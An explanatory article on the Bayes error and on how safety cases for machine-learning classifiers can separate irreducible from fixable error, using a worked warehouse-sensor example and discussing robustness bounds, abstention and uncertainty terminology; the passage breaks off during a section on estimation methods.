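# Telling irreducible model errors from fixable ones in safety cases

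## Model errors, the Bayes error and safety cases

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "hazard" and "no hazard". Engineers usually train one by giving a learning algorithm many labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match most of the labels. The model nearly always makes some mistakes on new inputs. If those mistakes can hurt people, the developer has to persuade a reviewer that the system is safe enough to use.

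Suppose that a model fails on 5% of its test cases, and a reviewer asks whether more work would help. The failure rate alone can't answer that question. The inputs may not contain enough information to determine the correct answer, as with a blurred photograph, in which case 5% could be close to the best that any model can achieve. Or there may be too little training data, or the architecture (the design of the network before training) may suit the task badly, and a better model could bring the rate down to 1%. To answer the reviewer, the developer also needs to know the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the same population of cases, with the same inputs and the same definition of the correct label.

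### The lowest error rate any classifier could reach

The definition of the Bayes error starts from the fact that an input does not always determine its label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of predicting a person's gender from their height. Among people 1.70 metres tall, perhaps 60% are men. A classifier that receives only the height must give the same answer for all of them, and the better answer, "male", is wrong 40% of the time.

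The 60% in this example is a posterior probability, the true probability of a label given the input. The usual notation is P(y|x) for label y and input x, or η(x) for the probability of the positive class when there are only two. A classifier that outputs class y for input x is correct with probability P(y|x). The best it can do is to output the most probable class, and even then it fails with probability 1 − max P(y|x), where the maximum runs over the classes. Averaging over all inputs, in proportion to how often each occurs, gives

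Bayes error = E[1 − max P(y|x)],

where E stands for the average. With two classes, the best output fails whenever the less probable class turns out to be the true one, so the formula becomes

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

An input contributes most to this average when η(x) = 0.5, because no rule can beat a coin toss on it, and very little when η(x) = 0.99. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) take the minimum over every function from inputs to labels, including ones that nobody knows how to build.

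Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two reasons why one input can carry different labels. The classes may overlap, as they do for height, or there may be label noise, as when a person sorting emails into "spam" and "not spam" clicks the wrong button. The two are mathematically interchangeable in learning theory because η(x) includes both, but the difference matters to a safety reviewer. Overlap produces real missed hazards, whereas a wrong label in the test set can make a correct output count as a failure.

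Developers can't directly measure a model's true error rate either. They estimate it from the held-out error, which is the error rate on examples they did not use to build the model, and this estimate varies with the sample. If the 5% came from 50 failures in 1,000 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. A model's measured error can even fall below the Bayes error by chance. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with exact class probabilities for every input, distinguishes accuracy on one sampled outcome per input from expected accuracy, which is calculated from those probabilities. Only the first can exceed the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

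*The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) recommends treating a test error below the Bayes error as a sign that test examples leaked into training. This check is sound on a large test set, but on a small one the test error can fall below the Bayes error by chance. If the Bayes error is 3.5%, the best possible classifier would typically make between 13 and 22 errors on 500 cases, so a measured error of 2.6% (13 errors) is no evidence of a leak.

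### Three parts of a model's error

The true error rate minus the Bayes error is the excess error, the part that a better model could remove. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, divide the excess in two and attach each part to a stage of development:

true error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error.

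Estimation error is the gap between the trained model and the best model that the same architecture could produce with different weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Developers reduce it during training. Approximation error is the gap between that best model and the best classifier of any kind. It depends on the architecture, so developers reduce it when they choose or enlarge the network. The Bayes error is the error that even the best classifier would make. Training cannot lower it, but Bensalem and colleagues note that data collection and preparation can, which is one reason researchers dispute the word "irreducible".

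The split was already in use in 2020, when Zhao, Banks and colleagues built a safety argument around the same three parts in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes decompositions with a further part, optimisation error, for the shortfall that remains when training stops before it reaches the best fit to the training data. In the three-part version, this shortfall falls under estimation error. Bensalem and colleagues' formal definition of a model's error gives every input a single true label, which, taken strictly, would make the Bayes error zero, so the split needs the probabilistic definition given above.

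Estimation and approximation error trade off against each other. A larger architecture can come closer to the best classifier, but it also gives training more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) argues that approximation error nearly disappears for large neural networks, because they can represent almost any function, while estimation error remains and tends to be high where data are sparse. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* points out that the classical theorems behind this view guarantee only that some network comes arbitrarily close to a given continuous function, without specifying how large that network has to be.

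Some excess error, however, can be fixed only by changing the method, not by collecting more data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work through a case in which every input has the label +1 with probability 0.9, so the Bayes error is 10%. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example errs whenever the copied label and the new label differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The error rate stays at about 18% however many examples the developer collects. Taking a majority vote among the nearest 100 examples instead removes most of the eight-point excess.

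Engineers often describe the same division in terms of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the first with a coin toss. Their example of the second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person may be just as unsure of the answer, but could look it up in a dictionary. The Bayes error belongs with aleatoric uncertainty, and estimation and approximation error belong with epistemic uncertainty. The terminology can be confusing, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for the gap that Bensalem and colleagues call estimation error.

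### A worked example

Consider a sensor that watches the path of a warehouse vehicle and returns a low, middle or high reading. A classifier has to decide from that reading alone whether a person is in the way. Suppose the true probabilities are as follows.

| Reading | Share of cases | Probability of a hazard | Best output | Contribution to the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.01 | No hazard | 0.9% |
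| Middle | 8% | 0.20 | No hazard | 1.6% |
| High | 2% | 0.50 | Either | 1.0% |

Each contribution is the share of cases multiplied by the smaller of the two class probabilities. The Bayes error is their sum, 0.9 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 3.5%. A model with a true error rate of 5% has 1.5 points of excess error, so the answer to the reviewer is that more work on the model could remove at most 1.5 points.

Those 1.5 points are a difference between two averages and do not correspond to a list of particular failures. Suppose the whole excess comes from middle readings for which the model wrongly outputs "hazard", and these readings make up 2.5% of all cases. Four-fifths of these outputs are false alarms, which contribute 2.0 points of error. A corrected model would output "no hazard" for these readings, removing the 2.0 points of false alarms but adding 0.5 points of missed hazards, so total error would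 fall by 1.5 points.

In the example, a hazard is present in exactly 3.5% of cases (0.9 + 1.6 + 1.0), so a classifier that outputs "no hazard" for every reading also reaches the Bayes error, even though it misses every person in the vehicle's path. Ushio and colleagues warn that when one class is rare, a rule that always picks the common class can have a low error rate without having learned anything. They prefer measures such as the balanced error rate, which averages the rate of false alarms among safe cases and the rate of misses among hazardous ones. Here, a classifier that outputs "hazard" on middle and high readings has an error rate of 8.3%, far above the Bayes error, but it misses only about a quarter of the hazards. Its balanced error rate is about 17%, against 50% for the classifier that never raises an alarm. The Bayes error is a lower limit on the rate of mistakes and does not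 measure harm, so a model can reach it and still be unfit for use.

### What a safety case is, and why the split matters to its author

A developer often answers such a reviewer with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which takes its wording from Defence Standard 00-56, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Aviation and nuclear engineering have long used safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as becoming central to AI governance.

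Lee and colleagues describe three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that the warehouse classifier errs on fewer than 4% of cases in operation. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as held-out test results. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to show that the test cases resemble those in the warehouse, because the claim concerns the operating conditions, meaning the situations in which the system is approved for use and how often each occurs. Zhao and colleagues show that if each input is weighted by its frequency in operation, the error rate equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure safety engineers already use.

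Most safety cases leave some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces this doubt to causes including the quality of the evidence and arguments that generalise from observations. A specific doubt of this kind is called a defeater, which is a reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, where the defeater is that unexpected turbulence may occur higher up.

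*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Either could apply to the claim that no model could do better than 3.5% on the warehouse readings. If another team reached 2.5% on a very large test set from the same warehouse, that would rebut the claim. Discovering that the hazard probabilities came from a different warehouse would undercut it, although 3.5% might still be right.

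Gohar and colleagues list infeasible safety requirements among the sources of defeaters, and here separating irreducible from fixable error is most directly useful to someone writing a safety case. Suppose the model's error rate is 5% and the Bayes error is 3.5%. If the requirement is an error rate below 4%, the model fails, but a better one could pass, so it is sensible to try retraining or a new architecture. If the requirement is 3%, no amount of work on the model will be enough. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a loop in which developers train a model, compute a bound on its error and, if the bound is too high, start again with additional data. With a 3% target, they would keep repeating the loop without ever legitimately meeting it.

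The author then has to look beyond the model, for example by changing the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how two classes that overlap on one measurement can separate completely when a second is added. Suppose that a second sensor divided the high readings into two equal groups, with hazard probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The high readings' contribution to the Bayes error would fall from 1.0% to 0.1%, lowering the total from 3.5% to 2.6%. Meeting the 3% requirement would then be possible but not guaranteed, since a model with more inputs generally needs more training data.

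Another option is to restrict the classifier's use. If the vehicle halts on every middle or high reading, the classifier has to decide only on low readings, where the best possible error rate is 1%. The vehicle then stops in a tenth of all cases. Zhao and colleagues recommend operational restrictions where evidence is insufficient, and expect operators to relax them as confidence grows. But more operating experience with the same sensor will not justify lifting a restriction that exists because of the Bayes error.

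Finally, the author may decide to stop trying to reduce the error. Ushio and colleagues advise that further training or a larger model is unlikely to help when the gap to the optimum is small, and this would apply to a model with 3.6% error against a requirement of 4%. If no available sensor or restriction brings the requirement within reach, stopping means not deploying the system.

All of these decisions depend on the 3.5%, which in the example came from given probabilities. In a real project the author has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, engineers will waste time looking for improvements that are not possible. If it is too high, say 4.8% for the warehouse, a model with a 5% error rate will look almost finished, and fixable failures will go into service labelled as unavoidable.

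## Stating what the limit depends on

The 3.5% limit in the warehouse example holds for one sensor, one definition of a hazard and one mix of readings, with a missed person counted as no worse than a false alarm. Whether an error is irreducible therefore depends on four choices: the model's inputs, the rule for the correct label, the population of cases and the weight given to each kind of error. A reviewer can't check a limit unless the safety case states these choices.

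### Inputs

A second sensor that only partly separated the high readings would lower the warehouse limit to 2.6%, as in the earlier calculation. If the sensor fully separated them, it would remove their entire 1.0-point contribution and lower the limit to 2.5%, although nothing about the warehouse had changed. *ProbabilityBench* uses the same effect in reverse and raises the Bayes error of its simulated tasks by hiding more of the facts that determine each label.

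An additional input can never raise the Bayes error, because a classifier can ignore it. Processing an input can raise the Bayes error but never lower it, because a classifier given the raw input could do the same processing itself. For example, if software shrinks each camera image to save computing time, the relevant limit is the one for the shrunken image, and an engineer who estimates it from full-size images will get a figure that is too low for the deployed system.

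Some uncertainty would remain with any practical sensor. A good enough sensor could establish whether a person is in the path now, but whether that person will step sideways in three seconds may not depend on anything measurable now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the extreme case, a coin toss, where further information would help only "Laplace's demon", an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle. In most engineering problems, more information can be obtained at some expense, so a reviewer needs to know whether "irreducible" means impossible to reduce or only too expensive to reduce.

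### The rule for the correct label

Some labels have a true answer even when the reading doesn't reveal it, such as whether a person was in the vehicle's path. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show a dog from behind. Someone who was present could supply the right label.

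Other labels rest only on judgement. Two experienced supervisors may disagree about whether a stack of pallets is "unsafe", and no further measurement will prove one of them right. Bensalem and colleagues count disagreement between labellers as a source of Bayes error, but how much error it produces depends on how the developer turns opinions into a label. Suppose 70% of supervisors would call a particular stack unsafe. If the label is the opinion of one supervisor chosen at random, the best output is "unsafe", and it is wrong 30% of the time. If the label is the majority vote of three, the same output is wrong about 22% of the time, and with a very large panel it is almost never wrong. The error also depends on viewing conditions, because annotators who see a different version of an image from the one the original labellers saw are answering a different question.

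Even when a label has a true answer, somebody has to record it, so it still needs a rule. Suppose the staff who label the warehouse footage overlook one person in ten, at random. Measured against their labels, the hazard probabilities for low, middle and high readings fall to 0.009, 0.18 and 0.45, and the limit falls from 3.5% to 3.15%. The labelling errors make the limit look better because some of the people whom no classifier could have detected now count as empty floor. A safety case should therefore define the limit by the outcome that matters and treat the recorded labels as imperfect evidence of it.

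### The population of cases

The Bayes error also changes with the operating conditions. If people cross the vehicle's path twice as often, in 7% of cases instead of 3.5%, and the sensor responds to people and to empty floor as before, the limit rises to about 6.0%. A high reading then indicates a person about 67% of the time instead of 50%, so "hazard" becomes the single best output for it. In a warehouse with half the original number of crossings, the limit would be 1.75%. A team that moved its system there could report a lower error rate without having improved the system.

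Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a statistician can use repeated tosses to estimate a coin's bias with a confidence interval, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. Likewise, a limit estimated from last year's recordings applies to next year only if there is some reason to expect similar conditions.

An average can also be the wrong summary for the people affected. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, observes that a deployed system handles only a finite number of cases, so its actual harm may be much larger than its expected harm. He argues that the maximum error matters more than the average for a diagnostic model that doctors will use on only a handful of patients. In the warehouse, this would mean reporting the limit separately for low, middle and high readings (1%, 20% and 50%), alongside the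 combined 3.5%.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An average rate is particularly misleading when someone can choose the inputs. Although only 1% of low readings occur when a person is present, an intruder who discovers that a certain fabric produces low readings can walk past the vehicle undetected every time.

Researchers study this problem mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a wrong output. A classifier is robust on a test case if it outputs the correct label for every input within a chosen distance of the original. Its certified robust accuracy is the share of test cases for which a verification method proves this robustness.

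Zhang and Sun show that the Bayes error limits this accuracy too. Even when every input has a definite label, so that the ordinary Bayes error is zero, two inputs with different labels may be closer together than the chosen distance. To be robust on either input, a classifier must give both of them that input's label, so it cannot be robust on both. The robustness requirement in effect blurs the classes into each other, and Zhang and Sun prove that such blurring can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. They also prove that no classifier can be robust on an input whose own label is uncertain, so with two classes the lowest possible robust error is at least twice the Bayes error.

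This definition of robustness is so strict that no classifier would count as robust on any case in the warehouse example, because every reading has some chance of either label. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that evaluations in practice use a weaker test, which only checks whether the outputs for neighbouring inputs match the original input's label, and they derive a separate bound for it. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they calculate that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best existing methods had improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave less than five percentage points to gain. However, the bound is an estimate, because it relies on probability densities inferred from samples of images that each consist of about 3,000 numbers. It also applies to one chosen distance, and a larger distance lowers it.

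Relaxing the requirement helps but does not remove the limit. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that have to be right for most neighbouring inputs instead of all. Their error is still at least as large as the minimum that the strict requirement would impose within a much smaller distance. The achievable error differs between ordinary operation and a deliberate attack, so whoever writes a safety case has to say which of the two a requirement concerns.

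### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose a missed person counts as a loss of 20 units and a false alarm as a loss of 1. When the probability of a hazard is η, the output "no hazard" has an expected loss of 20η, and "hazard" has an expected loss of 1 − η. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss whenever η is greater than 1/21, or about 0.048, so the classifier should raise it on middle readings as well as high ones.

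| Readings that trigger an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Total error | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 70.0 |
| High | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 51.0 |
| Middle and high | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 25.4 |
| All | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5 |

Adding middle readings cuts misses from 2.5% to 0.9% and halves the harm, but it raises total error from 3.5% to 8.3%. The policy with the lowest error rate is therefore not the least harmful.

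The exact price put on an injury hardly matters in this example. Raising the alarm on middle and high readings costs the least overall when a miss costs between 4 and 99 times as much as a false alarm. If the ratio is below 4, the classifier should ignore middle readings. If it is above 99, the classifier should treat every reading as a hazard, which means that the sensor is too poor for the job. People may reasonably object to putting any price on an injury, and a developer who does not want to do so can set a maximum miss rate instead. A maximum of 1% also leads to raising the alarm on middle and high readings.

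Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the best predictor as the one with the lowest expected loss on each input. The error rate is the special case in which every mistake has a loss of 1. Varshney argues that common loss functions are too abstract for safety work because they depend only on the predicted and true labels. The harm to people may also depend on the input. Failing to detect a person is worse when the vehicle is fully loaded and moving fast, so assigning the same loss to every missed detection may be too simple.

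### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, leaving the decision to a person or to a safe default such as stopping. Chow's rule (1970) specifies when it should. Suppose that every mistake carries a loss of 1 and every abstention a loss of c. The best available answer is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y|x), so abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever this probability exceeds c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule as abstaining when η(x) lies between c and 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version for many classes in which the loss from abstaining can vary with the input.

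If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the warehouse classifier should abstain on middle and high readings, which are 10% of cases. Its errors then fall to 0.9% of all cases, and the total penalty per 100 cases falls from 3.5 to 1.9. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, it should abstain only on high readings, and the total is 3.1. An error rate for such a system means little without the abstention rate, because a classifier could avoid all errors by always abstaining.

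The rule also applies when errors carry unequal penalties. With a penalty of 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for an abstention, the classifier should abstain when the hazard probability is between 0.015 and 0.7. The range extends closer to 0 than to 1 because the penalty for a miss is so much larger than for a false alarm. Middle and high readings both fall inside the range, and abstaining on them reduces the total penalty per 100 cases from 25.4 to 21.

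Exact posterior probabilities are never known in practice, but Chow's rule does not need them. It is enough to know on which side of each threshold the probability lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. When abstaining costs 0.1, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.9 for a middle reading leads to the same decision as the true value of 0.2. The objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), that the rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, therefore does not apply when the estimates fall on the correct side of each threshold.

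Sparse data cause a more serious problem. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the boundary between classes. Varshney considers this reasonable where there are many training examples, because the boundary then lies where the classes overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary depends on the assumptions of the learning method, and a case far from it can receive a confident answer that has no basis. He recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person.

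### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The standard view treats aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this view but say that the meaning of "reducible" depends on the setting, which consists of the inputs, the possible outcomes, the set of candidate models and the population. While these stay fixed, more training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If the developer adds a feature, aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic.

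The Bayes error is the lowest error that any possible classifier could achieve, so it doesn't depend on which models are considered, but some definitions of aleatoric uncertainty do. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that neither more data nor better optimisation can reduce "given the model class", and adds that a richer model can resolve some of it. Under this definition, an error may be "irreducible" even though a larger network would fix it.

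*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) demonstrates the problem on an artificial task with known probabilities and a curved boundary between two classes. The study trained neural networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. This extra uncertainty disappeared as the networks grew wider. More data would not have removed it, so an engineer following the usual view would have wrongly attributed it to noise in the data.

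In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) challenges the other half of the standard view with a two-region problem. All the training examples come from the first region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, every label equals a single hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model predicting a label there can only guess. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because anyone who knew the bit would know the label. But the training examples contain no information about the bit, so a million more examples from the first region would not help, while one example from the second would reveal the bit.

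Young uses this problem to prove that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with the usual measure of it. The definition is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The measure is mutual information, which here is the amount that learning the hidden bit would reveal about the label. All of the uncertainty in the second region is epistemic by this measure, but none of it fits the definition because more training data would not remove it. Young therefore proposes dividing uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

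In a warehouse, for example, a developer might record all the data in the main hall although the vehicle also serves a cold store, where condensation may or may not cause high readings. No number of further recordings from the main hall will show whether it does, but a single shift in the cold store might. Developers often train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but this measure can fail here too. Young tested this with groups of eight networks trained on a noisy version of the two-region problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of information). The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all of them had learned the same hedged answer.

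Defenders of the standard view can reasonably reply that an example from the second region is additional information, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote can "in principle" reduce epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues describe a similar defence by Sale and colleagues (2026), who hold that reducibility was always relative to a stated setup and that critics have found flaws only in particular mathematical frameworks. Young concedes that the contradiction disappears if data from any source may count. The response is that engineering practice depends on the narrower meaning, as when a system reacts to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

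More data eventually helps if a small share of it comes from the second region, so a defender could also object that the construction is extreme. Young's bounds show that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one case in 10,000 comes from the cold store, a random sample of 5,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing none.

Young's theorems and the experiment by Alamri and colleagues undermine the inference from "more data did not help" to "no model could do better", but they leave the concept of Bayes error intact. Once the hidden bit has a value, the input determines the label in the second region, so the Bayes error there is zero and all of the model's error is excess error.

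Other critics prefer to drop the two-way split. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers repeatedly confuse a model's predictions with the process that generates the data, and *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* calls a strict division detrimental for many practical tasks. Alamri and colleagues would keep the terms if authors name the resource that can change, such as data, computation or model size. This position seems the most useful for a safety case because a reviewer can then test the claim that an error is irreducible.

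### Writing the choices down

The author should record these choices before anyone estimates the limit, and five entries are enough. Otherwise, a developer who has seen the results could pick whichever population or labelling rule makes the model seem to have little room to improve.

1. List everything that reaches the classifier at the moment of decision, after any compression or cropping. Name the sensors that the developer considered and left out, with the reason.
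2. State the rule for the correct label, and how the developer establishes it. If it rests on judgement, say whose judgement, and how several opinions become one label.
3. List the operating conditions with the estimated frequency of each, and mark any that the data do not cover. Say whether anyone has the means and a motive to choose the inputs.
4. Give a range for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and the cost of abstaining if the system can abstain. Check whether the best policy changes within the range.
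5. Say what "irreducible" rules out: more data of the same kind, data from a new source, a larger model or a new sensor.

For the warehouse, the claim might be that no classifier, whatever its size or training data, can achieve an error rate below 3.5% from one reading of the present sensor. The claim would rely on video review to establish whether a person was in the path, and it would apply to the mix of readings recorded in the main hall. If a miss is between 4 and 99 times as harmful as a false alarm and the system cannot abstain, the least harmful classifier has an error rate of 8.3%. Neither figure covers the cold store or deliberate evasion, and the author would have to estimate both again if the vehicle moved to another building or received a second sensor.

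## What a finite dataset can prove about the limit

The warehouse claim, that no classifier can achieve an error rate below 3.5%, is a lower bound on the Bayes error. Test results alone give only upper bounds. If a model's true error rate is 4%, the Bayes error is at most 4%, but a thousand failed attempts to do better do not prove that 4% is the limit. Calling an error irreducible requires a lower bound above zero, and for most kinds of input, establishing one requires an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

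### Any model gives an upper bound

No classifier's true error rate can be below the Bayes error, so an upper confidence limit on one model's true error rate is also an upper confidence limit on the Bayes error. In the earlier example of 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the 95% interval ran from 3.7% to 6.5%, so the Bayes error is unlikely to exceed 6.5%. The 3.7% is a lower limit for this model only, not for the Bayes error, because another model might reach 1%.

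This reasoning works for any population and any kind of model, provided that the test cases are independent and come from the stated population, the labels are correct, and the developer fixed the model before testing. Picking the best of several models on the same test set weakens the result. Suppose a team tests 20 models and the best one makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases. The upper limit would be 4.3% if the team had tested only that model, but allowing for the 20 comparisons raises it to about 5.0%.

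Nobody can tell from the test results how far this upper bound lies above the Bayes error. Part of the gap is estimation error, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that it is guaranteed to shrink at a known rate with more data, whatever the population. Approximation error has no such guarantee and can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the developer moves to richer architectures.

### Why the data cannot rule out a limit of zero

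Suppose a camera replaces the warehouse sensor and can produce a billion different images, all equally likely. The labels could arise in two ways.

- **Noisy labels.** Whatever the image, the presence of a person is a fair coin toss, made afresh for each case. The Bayes error is 50%.
- **A fixed rule.** Somebody tosses a coin once for each of the billion images and writes the results in a table. From then on, each image always has the label in the table. The Bayes error is zero, because a classifier that contained the table would never be wrong.

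A developer now collects 1,000 labelled images. The chance that any image occurs twice is about 0.05%. If none does, each label comes from a separate coin toss, made in advance if the labels follow a fixed rule and on the spot if they are noisy. Every possible set of 1,000 labels is then equally likely either way, so no statistical test can tell the two cases apart.

So no useful lower bound on the Bayes error can be valid for every population. Suppose a method's lower bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the population. When a fixed rule determines the labels, the Bayes error is zero and any bound above zero is wrong, so the method can produce one in at most 5% of samples. Noisy labels generate the same samples, except in the 0.05% of cases where an image repeats. The method will therefore report zero at least about 95% of the time, even when the true Bayes error is 50%.

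The argument also holds for biased coins. If the person filling in the table used hazard probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.50 for three types of image, the data would look like data from the original warehouse with its 3.5% limit, but the Bayes error would still be zero.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar result for η(x), the probability that a given input x has label 1. If exact inputs never repeat, any 95% confidence interval for η(x) that is valid for every population must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. When the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, the average length of such an interval is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, however much data is collected.

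Repeated inputs can rule out the fixed rule, which is impossible if the same image appears twice with different labels. The original warehouse sensor has only three readings, so each one recurs often, and 100,000 independent cases would be enough to place the Bayes error between roughly 3.4% and 3.6% with no further assumption. Lee and Barber (2021) show in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that intervals valid for every population can become short only if the number of distinct inputs that make up most of the population is well below the square of the sample size. For 1,000 cases, the boundary is around a million distinct inputs.

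The square appears because the number of repeats depends on how many pairs of images could match. A sample of 100,000 from the billion images would contain about five repeated images. If the labels were coin tosses, all five pairs would agree in only one of 32 samples, so if they did agree, the developer would have some evidence of a fixed rule after seeing only 0.01% of the images. Real camera images are far more varied and almost never repeat exactly. Copies of one recording don't count as repeats, because they share a single outcome.

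Unlabelled footage does not help, because the uncertainty is about the labels. Lee and Barber show that their lower limit on interval length stays the same even if the developer knows exactly how often each input occurs.

A developer might try to create repeats by sorting the images into three types and counting the hazards in each. The counts give a sound lower bound on the error of a classifier that receives only the type. But sorting is a form of processing, which can raise the Bayes error, so the limit for a classifier that receives the whole image may be much lower.

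Engineers may doubt that any real hazard follows a table of coin tosses. Their doubt is a good reason to believe that the labels are partly noisy, but it comes from knowledge of warehouses, not from the sample. Small changes to an input can also matter a great deal in practice, as when adding the word "not" to a page of instructions reverses the correct label. A developer who assumes that similar inputs have similar labels should therefore state that assumption in the safety case and justify it.

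### How slowly an estimate can converge

The camera example also shows a limit on how accurately any method can estimate the Bayes error. The Bayes error is 50% under noisy labels and zero under a fixed rule, but the samples look the same. An estimate of 25% is off by 25 percentage points in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them. Any method's average error must therefore be at least about 25 points in one of the two cases. A larger sample does not remove the problem, since there is always a population with more distinct images.

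A method might still work well on each particular population once the sample is large enough. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, show that even such a method cannot guarantee how quickly its error shrinks. For any method of estimating the Bayes error from labelled examples, and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a population for which the method's average error is at least as large as the corresponding number in the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

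For example, a developer might promise only that the average error will be below 1/log₁₀(n) for a sample of n cases. This bound is too weak to be useful, since it allows an error of 33 percentage points at 1,000 cases and 17 points at a million. Yet for every method there is a population on which the average error repeatedly violates the bound as the sample grows. The theorem holds even when the inputs are whole numbers, so the difficulty is not limited to images or other continuous measurements.

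The theorem rules out any calculation of the form "10 million cases are enough to estimate the Bayes error to within one point" unless it includes an assumption about the population. It also means that an estimate can be stable and still wrong. Under the fixed rule, an estimate based on the labels of the most similar other images would still be close to 50% after 10 million cases, and would approach zero only when the sample included most of the billion images.

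However, the theorem concerns the worst population for each method, so it does not show that estimates are poor for typical engineering problems. An estimate may also still converge to the right answer as the sample grows. Devroye proves in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* that the error rate of a majority vote among the nearest training examples approaches a limit for every population. With 101 neighbours, by his formula, the limit is at most about 1.04 times the Bayes error, so a limiting error of 5.2% would imply a Bayes error of at least 5%. Developers cannot use this directly, because they do not know how far the error rate of a vote based on their own sample is from its limit.

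The same problem arises in regression, where a model predicts a number and the counterpart of the Bayes error is the lowest achievable average squared error. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, report that no estimate of this error converges quickly for all populations. They then study estimators for cases where the average outcome changes at a limited rate as the input changes.

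### The assumption each method adds

Every practical method avoids these results by excluding some populations or by collecting a different kind of data.

| Family of methods | Added assumption | Why it excludes the fixed rule | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | η(x) changes slowly between similar inputs | Similar inputs can stand in for repeats | A small detail that decides the label |
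| Divergences and densities | Each class is spread smoothly over the inputs | The table makes the classes jump from image to image | Regions where one class never occurs |
| Repeated labels | Each input has several independent labels, drawn with the true probabilities | Labels from the table would always agree | Annotators who share the same misunderstanding |
| Ordered soft labels | The scores rank inputs by their true η(x) | Inputs with the same score must have the same η(x) | Scores that ignore relevant information |

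For nearest neighbours, the developer needs a figure for how fast η(x) can change, as well as the assumption that it is smooth, because a smooth curve can still rise and fall many times between two neighbouring examples.

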